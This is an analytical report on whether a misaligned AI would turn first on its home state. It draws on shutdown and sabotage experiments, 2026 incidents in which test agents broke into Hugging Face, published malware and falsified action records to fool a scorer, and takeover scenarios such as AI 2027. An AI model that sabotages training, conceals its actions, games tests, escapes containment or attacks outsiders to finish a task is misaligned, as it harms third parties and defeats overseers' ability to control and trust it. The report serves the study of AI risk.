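That is a failure of oversight, but it isn't an attack on anybody. The design also gave models no way to prevent a stop request, so a model that would have talked its operator out of making one would have scored perfectly. The only goals involved were tasks that the researchers or users had set, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a misaligned goal from training might resist more.

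Perez cites another benchmark, built from realistic, non-threatening situations. Models misbehaved in about 16 percent of cases where the motive was to avoid shutdown, compared with 26 percent where it was to save effort. On this evidence, resistance to shutdown is a real but fairly minor fault in current models.

### Acting against the developer's own research

Lynch and colleagues looked for newer kinds of failure in models released up to mid-2026. In some of their scenarios, the model's opponent was its own developer. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The project lead had scheduled a training run over Gemini's objection that the run might stop another model from saying that it withdrew its consent to an experiment.

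Gemini interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of those 19. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once in 20 runs. Many of the others blocked or changed the training without permission but told the team.

This is closer to step 3 than the blackmail test in one respect, since the model acted against a project of the company that built it. But Gemini did not face shutdown. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for failures, and they adjusted this scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They caution against using the results to rank models. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be an evaluation.

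In another experiment, a model read transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction and labeled each one as compliant or non-compliant. The researchers told the model that its own developer would use the transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labeled the transcripts "compliant" 85.6 percent of the time. When the researchers told it instead that the "compliant" label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7 percent.

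Bostrom argued that software would have more reason to guard its goals than its survival, and these results partly fit that prediction. The models were protecting their refusals to help with mass surveillance or to cause distress to AI systems, though, not a desire to keep running. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7 percent, mostly because it then declined to give a label. Declining openly threatens a developer much less than falsifying its training data does.

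Only one of the scenarios resembles an attempt to leave. An operator told an agent running on Gemini to shut down, and its instructions said to comply gracefully. The agent first saved its memory files on a public site. When the operator objected, it removed the visible request for readers to copy them but kept a hidden copy elsewhere. It did nothing to harm the operator. This is a single case, with no estimate of how often such behavior occurs, but it shows that a model can respond to a threat from its operator by trying to get out of the operator's reach.

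### Agents inside four companies

Developers also run agents on their own networks, often with broad access to code and computing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

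METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small, or "minimal", rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026). They did not have the means to make one highly robust, so a company that made a serious effort to find and remove them would probably have succeeded.

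The assessment supports part of the claim that a misaligned AI would turn first on the state that built it. Agents that work inside a company would most likely start a rogue deployment on that company's machines, and all four companies are American. But METR chose to examine agents inside developers, so it was very unlikely to find that the danger began anywhere else. A small deployment might also do the company little harm beyond using some of its computing power.

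The conclusion applies to the agents the companies were using in February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The companies had some influence over the first exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite this.

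### The experimenter chooses the obstacle

Alex had damaging information about only one person, Johnson, who was also about to wipe Alex. A model that always attacks the nearest obstacle would blackmail Johnson, but so would a model that uses whatever leverage it finds. The 96 percent blackmail rate is consistent with both, and step 3 is true only of the first kind of model.

A better test would assign the threat and the opportunity to different people. Suppose an engineer in Seattle is going to shut the model down, but the damaging emails concern a manager at a cloud company in Dublin who could start a second copy. If the model still focused on the engineer, that would be evidence for step 3. If it targeted the manager, it would have turned first on someone who had never threatened it, in a country that hadn't built it. The researchers could then vary who has the secret, the off-switch and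 the spare computers, and see which of these best predicts whom the model targets.

No published test appears to make a government the obstacle, although a small or recent one could easily have escaped notice. The six stop requests that Biyani and colleagues used include an emergency halt by a human overseer and a cancellation by the team that requested the work, but no order from a public authority. In the scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, project leads, employers and users stand in the model's way.

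Governments do appear in one of those scenarios, in which an agent at a fictional version of Anthropic discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and its managers told it to drop the matter. In most runs, models kept the information inside the company, but in a few they sent internal data to outsiders, including a journalist and government contacts. A model in conflict with its developer might therefore see the state as a possible ally, the opposite of what step 4 would suggest. These runs are too few to establish a tendency, and a model that wants to expose a misleading safety result isn't much like one that wants to escape control.

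The gap may exist partly because governments usually act through companies. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic. An agent reading company email would probably learn of such an order from an employee, who would also carry it out. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving a model two versions of a shutdown notice, one from an executive and one from an executive acting on a court order, and a way to contact both the company and the court.

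Even people alarmed by the existing experiments don't use them to predict which country would suffer first. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites the 2025 blackmail study as evidence that developers cannot control what they build. It adds that many experts believe a rogue superintelligence would destroy its host nation and all other nations. The study gives some support to the claim about control but has no bearing on the claim about nations, since the whole experiment took place inside one imaginary company.

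## What the incidents of 2026 reached first

The targets that AI agents chose when they broke into real computer systems in 2026 are better evidence on step 3 than anything that happened at Summit Bridge. In the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers decided whom the model could threaten. Nobody limited the agents' targets in that way, and many of the agents could reach the open internet.

Most of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer or outside evaluator tells a model to hack a practice target, usually with some safeguards turned off, to find out what it can do. The agents therefore already had orders to attack something, and the question is why they went on to attack systems that weren't part of the test.

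### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In the best documented case, on May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access. One of the few tools it could use was Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that supplied agents with software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed.

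Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By May 26, agents had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert followed the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. By July 4, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it went down. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and rebuilt it. OpenAI says the rebuild had the side effect of clearing the message board. The tests resumed on July 7.

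Agents in the new tests had a message board running again by the end of July 8, and some were back on the internet. On July 10, one agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They took credentials and some data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

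Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, which had not connected the intrusion with its own tests, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected.

On July 19, agents gained control of a group of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Their activity set off another alert. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and told the public on July 21.

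If we look only at the order of events, this case fits the claim that a misaligned AI would turn first on the state that built it. The first system the agents misused, and the first one they put out of action, belonged to their developer. The outside company they broke into was also American.

It fits step 2 less well. OpenAI could have stopped the agents on June 27 but chose not to. The company that obstructed the intrusion was its victim, Hugging Face, which cut the agents off within about two days of the break-in. Hugging Face was also partly lucky, because a large share of the agents had already stopped running early on July 12, for reasons that remain unclear.

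OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, but no law enforcement agency. If American officials learned of the intrusion only from the public announcements, it was over before they could have given any orders.

### A check that didn't exist

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents did this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

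The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. But some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

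Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had never turned this check on, but the agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how it worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) and others had first described the attack as an attempt to steal answers, but METR concluded that fooling the scorer was a more important motive.

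Hugging Face was therefore a target because of the information it might hold. One of the leading agents on the board also assigned others to check whether Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test itself, since a connection might let agents swap the impossible programs for easier ones. They found no connection, and the leading agent seemed to drop the idea, though it could also have gone silent because its run ended shortly afterward.

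A desire to keep running explains very little of this behavior. Some of the agents' experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. "Recruiter" agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer for the good of the group. Several did, and crashed or ended their own runs. This resembles Bostrom's point that software has more reason to protect its goal than to survive, except that the goal here was a passing score for a group of similar agents.

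When Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys, the agents that were still running didn't retaliate. One considered making a new key, found that it couldn't, and decided to wait. Another posted to the board that this line of attack no longer worked. Losing a key is a much smaller threat than being switched off, so this is only weak evidence about how they would have responded to a shutdown.

The agents did interfere with one form of oversight, the records of their own actions. At least 20 percent of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with these records, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. The agents that explained their reasons were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records, so if the agents had falsified more, OpenAI's staff could have lost track of what they were doing, even if no agent meant to deceive them.

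METR's findings on motive are the best available, but they have some large caveats. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and METR warns that Sol may have painted too charitable a picture. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and those dates excluded the events of July 19.

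### When the internet was already open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic has not named the three organisations affected or their countries.

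The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available. Claude didn't have to break out of the environment, and the first systems it attacked belonged to outsiders.

The victims were largely accidental. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

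Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with the same name and published it on PyPI, a public library of software, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new software. Claude hadn't known the company existed, but it used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. This resembles the hypothetical case of the Kenyan payment network, on a very small scale, because the victim was whoever the malware reached.

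The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, before the first misuse of Artifactory. Anthropic discovered all three only on July 24, and neither of the two victims it had managed to contact by the end of that month had noticed anything. The earliest known break-ins of 2026 therefore hit outside organisations, though earlier ones may remain undiscovered.

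Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked another company during a cybersecurity test after an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The partner was again Irregular. A source told Mann that the model also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta did not identify the victim, as Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company.

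The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

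This incident comes closest to testing step 3 against a government, because a state body ran the agents and could switch them off. None of the agents tried to attack AISI's systems or break out of the test environment. They targeted strangers on the internet who might help them finish the exercise. But until July 28, AISI had done nothing to hinder them, so they had little reason to treat it as an obstacle.

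### A Chinese model, a chatbot and an instruction to escape

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the only model in these cases that came from outside the United States. It escaped a test environment by exploiting a network error in AISI's testing software. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that the tester was Frontier Security, an American organisation. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the model did not go on to hack anyone.

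Moonshot developed Kimi K3 in China, an American organisation ran the test, and the faulty software was British. Moonshot had no special power to halt the test, and the model's weights are public, as Insurance Journal (2026) notes. The Americans testing Kimi K3 were best placed to stop it.

In September, another OpenAI model was training on a search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On September 20, it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and test the system further. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The chatbot service suffered no reported harm. The main harm was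 probably to OpenAI, which lost training time because of its own response.

In an April 2026 test, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape. The test is sometimes grouped with these incidents, but because the model was following an instruction, it is evidence of ability and little evidence of which target a misaligned system would choose.

### Visits to government websites

Agents also reached the American government. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had made unexpected use of two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and of data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the information was public and that OpenAI found no sign of a break-in.

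Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more serious case in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a simple hack of a website belonging to the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also reported misuse of sites at the Justice and Commerce Departments and in five states, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

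Government systems were among the targets, at least in the sense that an agent tried to hack one. Although the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the pattern doesn't look like an attempt to weaken a regulator. The Education Department's civil rights office, which deals with discrimination in schools, has no power to shut down an AI model, and the SEC and Census sites are obvious places to look up facts. Without the agents' reasoning, this remains an inference.

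One possible victim was outside the United States. 0dev's *OpenAI Promises New Transparency Framework for Reporting AI Agent Misalignment Incidents*, a short item on a little-known site, refers to reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. This is weak evidence without a better source.

### The cases side by side

For each case, the table lists the first system the agents used or entered without permission. It leaves out the German wiki and the Mythos Preview test.

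| Case | Developer's country | First system reached | Outside victims and their country | Motive | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July | United States | OpenAI's Artifactory | Hugging Face (United States); users of other online services (not given) | Learn how a test was scored | Stolen code, credentials and data; an outage and rebuilding work at OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | A real company with a fictional target's name | That company (not given) | Capture a flag | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of data |
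| Claude Mythos 5 | United States | PyPI | A security company (not given); 15 systems ran the malware | Capture a flag | Stolen credentials |
| Anthropic research model | United States | A company's application | That company (not given) | Capture a flag | A break-in, which the model ended itself |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | United States | A company's systems | That company (not given) | Apparently to complete a hacking test | Changes to internal systems |
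| AISI tests, July | United States | Public websites, including GitHub | Software maintainers and others (not given) | Solve a hacking exercise | None found |
| Kimi K3 | China | The network outside the test environment | None known | Not reported | None known |
| OpenAI research model, September | United States | A public chatbot service | None known | Apparently to complete a search task | None known outside OpenAI; training paused |
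| Government websites | United States, where known | Not clear | American federal and state agencies | Not reported | None found |

In these cases, models broke into the internal systems of five outside organisations. The models' developers have named only Hugging Face, so it is impossible to say what share of the harm fell on the United States. The total harm was also small, and nobody lost electricity or medical care. The losses so far are therefore a poor guide to how the harm from a disaster would be distributed.

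### In the way of the task

Who gets hit first seems to vary across the incidents in the table. The OpenAI agents hit their developer first, while those in the Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases hit outsiders. The difference probably comes from where the agents started. OpenAI's agents were in a closed environment, and Artifactory lay between them and the internet. The others already had a way out, and they left the systems of their developer or evaluator alone.

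We would expect this of agents that attack whatever will help them finish a task. If they had seen their overseers as a danger, they would have had reason to act against them with or without internet access. The cases differ in their models, tasks and instructions, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it counts against reading the misuse of Artifactory as a first strike on the developer. An agent that starts inside a company's network must usually pass through something the company owns before it can reach anyone else.

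OpenAI's agents also kept attacking its systems after they had internet access. On July 9, some of them tried to plant altered software in Artifactory. OpenAI says the aim was to get one of the test's target machines to run it, which would have let the agents complete their task. The July 19 takeover looks most like an attack on the developer, but it is also one of the least understood episodes, because OpenAI describes what the agents did without saying what they were trying to achieve, and METR didn't examine it.

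Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents hadn't really run amok. Anthropic similarly found no evidence in its own incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and blames the test setup more than the models' values. That explanation is plausible for the research model that stopped when it realised its target was real, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company's systems and kept going.

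Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods, after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argued in response that such models "use early forms of instrumental convergence to complete the assigned task" even when this means getting around their instructions.

The Hugging Face attack fits that description well in one respect, since the agents gathered credentials, computing power, access to other people's machines and the help of hundreds of other agents. This is good evidence that current agents will acquire resources without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that they will try to keep themselves running, which matters more for step 1.

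The difference may not last. An agent that treats a network restriction as a problem to solve could treat a shutdown order the same way, since being stopped also prevents it from finishing its task. The developer would then become a target by doing its job. Training may encourage agents to treat restrictions this way. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent in training had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. This supports Maier and colleagues' argument that training can favor getting around restrictions, although none of OpenAI's examples involved a shutdown.

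In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the missing safeguards (the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses) reduced the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to see agents behave like this very often. But developers routinely train and test their newest models with fewer safeguards, and a dangerous model would exist inside its developer before anyone released it. The argument that a misaligned AI would turn first on the state that built it starts at this stage, when conditions like those in the incidents are fairly normal.

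The incidents are much weaker evidence about countries. American companies built nearly all the models and run many of the internet's largest services, so agents that chose targets without regard to nationality would often hit an American one first. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the only foreign participant in the Hugging Face case was a Chinese open model that offered the defense help against the American model.

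A better test would need a model running far from the country that developed it. Kimi K3 may have been such a case, but it attacked nobody. If it had broken into whatever was nearest and most useful, the first victim could well have been the American organisation testing it, leaving China, where it was developed, untouched.

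## Scenarios and exercises that play out a loss of control

The incidents of 2026 did little damage, and no government lost control of anything. Several writers have imagined what a more capable system would do, and RAND has asked officials and analysts how they would respond to one.

### A patient adviser

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a misaligned model that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 plans to make the next model serve it instead of OpenBrain. It will get to design that model if it keeps OpenBrain's trust, so it doesn't attack the company or try to escape.

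OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and an insider leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The US government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The next model, Agent-5, is ready in November. Within a few months, most senior American officials trust its advice. It could plausibly launch a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it keeps earning trust. Agent-5 combines two of the four responses to a nearby obstacle, concealment and continued service.

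In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both AIs are misaligned, and they have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. In 2029 the two governments end their arms race by replacing both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and almost everyone dies.

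If deceiving a government counts as acting against it, the US government is among the first targets in this scenario, which gives step 3 some support. But the American public gets richer for more than two years after the deception begins, then dies at the same time as people in countries that never built an advanced AI, so the harm is not concentrated on the developing state.

Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's AIs are "not in a rush" and wait until they are almost certain to survive without people. Their waiting depends heavily on the assumed speed of progress, because an AI that is already far more capable than its overseers can wait with little risk, while one that improves slowly may be discovered or replaced first.

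The best-known revisions to the scenario concern its dates. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to the team's single most likely year for AI to automate all human work, but that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later by publication. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. The group has since put some effort into avoiding the outcome. In July 2026, co-author Thomas Larsen discussed a plan for a verified US-Chinese slowdown with Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Slower development might change whom Agent-5 deceives, which a later date alone doesn't, because overseers would have longer to catch it.

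### The Chinese AI that sells out China

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, questions isolated copies about their research, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its makers intended. DeepCent fears falling further behind and settles for a quick fix that doesn't work.

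In July 2028, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and wants resources in space for its own research. If America wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few percent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. Around 2030, protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

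Of these stories, this one comes closest to the full four-step argument. China builds a misaligned AI, the AI betrays China, and China's rulers lose power while other governments survive. But DeepCent-2 betrays them because a stronger AI abroad can offer it something and its position inside the Chinese state gives it something to offer in return, not because they might switch it off. The losers are also mainly China's leaders. Its citizens get elections and are far better off than anyone in the other ending.

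American officials in the scenario fear the same kind of betrayal. When they plan for a rogue AI in August 2027, they worry most that it will escape and ally with a foreign adversary. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and came back to destroy it with an army mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. An AI that did this would turn on the state that built it only after escaping and finding a foreign protector. The protector would then become a second hosting state, with some influence over what the system did next.

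### Stories in which the system leaves

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a misaligned system, U3, built by a fictional company called OpenEye. Commercial and geopolitical competition leads people to ignore the warning signs. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of OpenEye's computers, then spreads copies of itself elsewhere. Later it helps start a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens that cause societies to collapse. A small number of people survive under its control.

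The order of events fits step 3 quite well at first, since U3 acts against its developer, OpenEye, before anyone else. U3 deceives the US government and then uses it, since US armed forces do some of the damage. But the war also harms China, which did not build U3. Both countries have strong militaries, and U3 has reason to set them against each other because together they could do the most to stop it. It would have the same reason if a company in a small country had built it.

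Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company named Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which secretly copies itself outside the company. The copy runs on other people's machines, acquires money and finds humans to work for it. It then arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer worldwide. People need AI to develop treatments, so they give it more computing power, and in the end humanity dies out.

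Sable first steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic, but the theft does the company no visible harm. Galvanic's home government has little part in the story because it never finds out what is happening. Once the copy has left, Sable has no more reason to attack that government than any other. The pandemic is worldwide from the start, and a country's losses would probably depend more on its hospitals and supply of treatments than on whether Galvanic was based there.

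### A swarm without a plot

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive forecasts what a later swarm of agents might do if it were as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable (Amodei, 2026). Amodei worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within hours that he agreed about the need to slow down, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

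Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics about how this would happen. He doesn't describe an order of events or a role for the American government, so the swarm of agents presumably bypasses the government.

Earlier behavior by OpenAI's agents suggests how such a swarm might choose its first machines. The German wiki mentioned among the incidents was a largely dormant programmers' site. Franzen reports that agents calling themselves OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts there under more than 3,700 identities. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The agents' internet access was supposed to be effectively read-only, but the old site accepted changes through the kind of web request they could still make. They used a German site because it was easy to write to, and researchers have since found at least 10 other websites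 that OpenAI's agents used similarly.

Botnets built by people also spread wherever security is weak. In 2016, three Americans created Mirai, a program that took over cameras and internet routers whose owners had never changed the factory passwords. Many of the devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Later that year, a British hacker working for a competitor used a Mirai botnet to disrupt a phone company in Liberia. Mirai came from one country, took over devices in others and disrupted service in yet another.

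Experts at security companies disagree about whether an AI swarm could do anything on the scale Amodei describes. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. This disagreement matters less for the question of which country suffers, because an attack on software used worldwide would harm many countries even if it didn't reach the whole internet.

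The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so if the damage were proportional to output, it would bear about a quarter of the damage even if the swarm came from a Chinese model. The American share would have to be well above that to support step 4. The total would also be small compared with the other scenarios. Even $500 billion is less than half a percent of annual world output, so this would be a bounded loss of control unless it grew much worse.

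Step 2 holds up better than step 4 here. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out to Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A hijacked camera can't run an advanced model. If the swarm relies on a commercial model, the company can watch its activity and cut it off. If it runs an open-weight model, it still needs access to suitable chips. Most of those chips are in the United States, so American companies and officials would remain a major obstacle even to a swarm that had spread around the world.

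### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND ran its two-hour Robot Insurgency exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. They played senior officials on the committee that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Seventeen participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the 17 officials took part in one session, so the other three sessions consisted mostly of analysts.

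The exercise begins after a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

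Participants' recommendations depended largely on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require an assertive response to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. For a terrorist attack, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. For a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

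Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and neutralizing dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems, but participants thought the government had little ability to do this selectively. It would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them foreign. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Because participants were uncertain about further attacks, they also leaned toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

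A week of confusion is realistic, since Hugging Face and OpenAI took that long to connect their investigations after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. If American officials spent such a week preparing for war with China, their response could do more harm than the original attack. A misaligned AI that wanted to protect itself would have reason to prolong the confusion. The United States might then suffer heavily because of its military power and its rivalry with China, even if the AI came from elsewhere.

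The exercise is weak evidence about whom an AI would attack. RAND wanted to learn how American officials might respond to a crisis, so it put the deaths in an American city. It also did not present the United States as the known builder of the agents, since participants wanted a better way to find out where the agents had come from or who owned them.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, exercise participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. As in RAND's exercise, an AI failure and an attack by a rival state could be hard to tell apart, but here the trouble started at the developer, where many people would look first.

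RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about criminals rather than a rogue system, but they raised a difficulty for step 2. The criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public backing and government money, so acting against the developer would mean admitting that the state had made a mistake. A state that helped build a system may therefore have the legal power to stop it but be slower to use that power than a country with no stake in the company. The exercise then introduced an equally capable open-weight model, which took away the influence the government had over the first one.

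No exercise published in 2026 appears to ask which country a misaligned AI would act against first.

### Comparing the stories

The table leaves out the IST and European exercises, which give too little information about the harm.

| Scenario | First act | Role of the home government | Where the damage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Sabotages its developer's safety research | Deceived, then used | Worldwide, at about the same time |
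| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending (China's AI) | Deceives its developer | Deceived, then betrayed to a rival | China's leadership |
| Clymer | Secretly takes over its developer's computers | Deceived, then used in a war | The United States and China, then worldwide |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Copies itself out of its developer | Bypassed | Worldwide |
| Amodei | Not specified | Not specified; presumably bypassed | Across the internet |
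| RAND | Attacks vehicles, robots and infrastructure | Attacked, but not known to be the home government | The United States and other countries |

In the four complete stories, the system deceives or steals from its developer before it harms anyone else. This may only reflect where the system starts, as it may have with OpenAI's agents and Artifactory. None of the stories begins with an open attack on the state. The home government suffers alone in only one story, in which the AI has found a foreign buyer.

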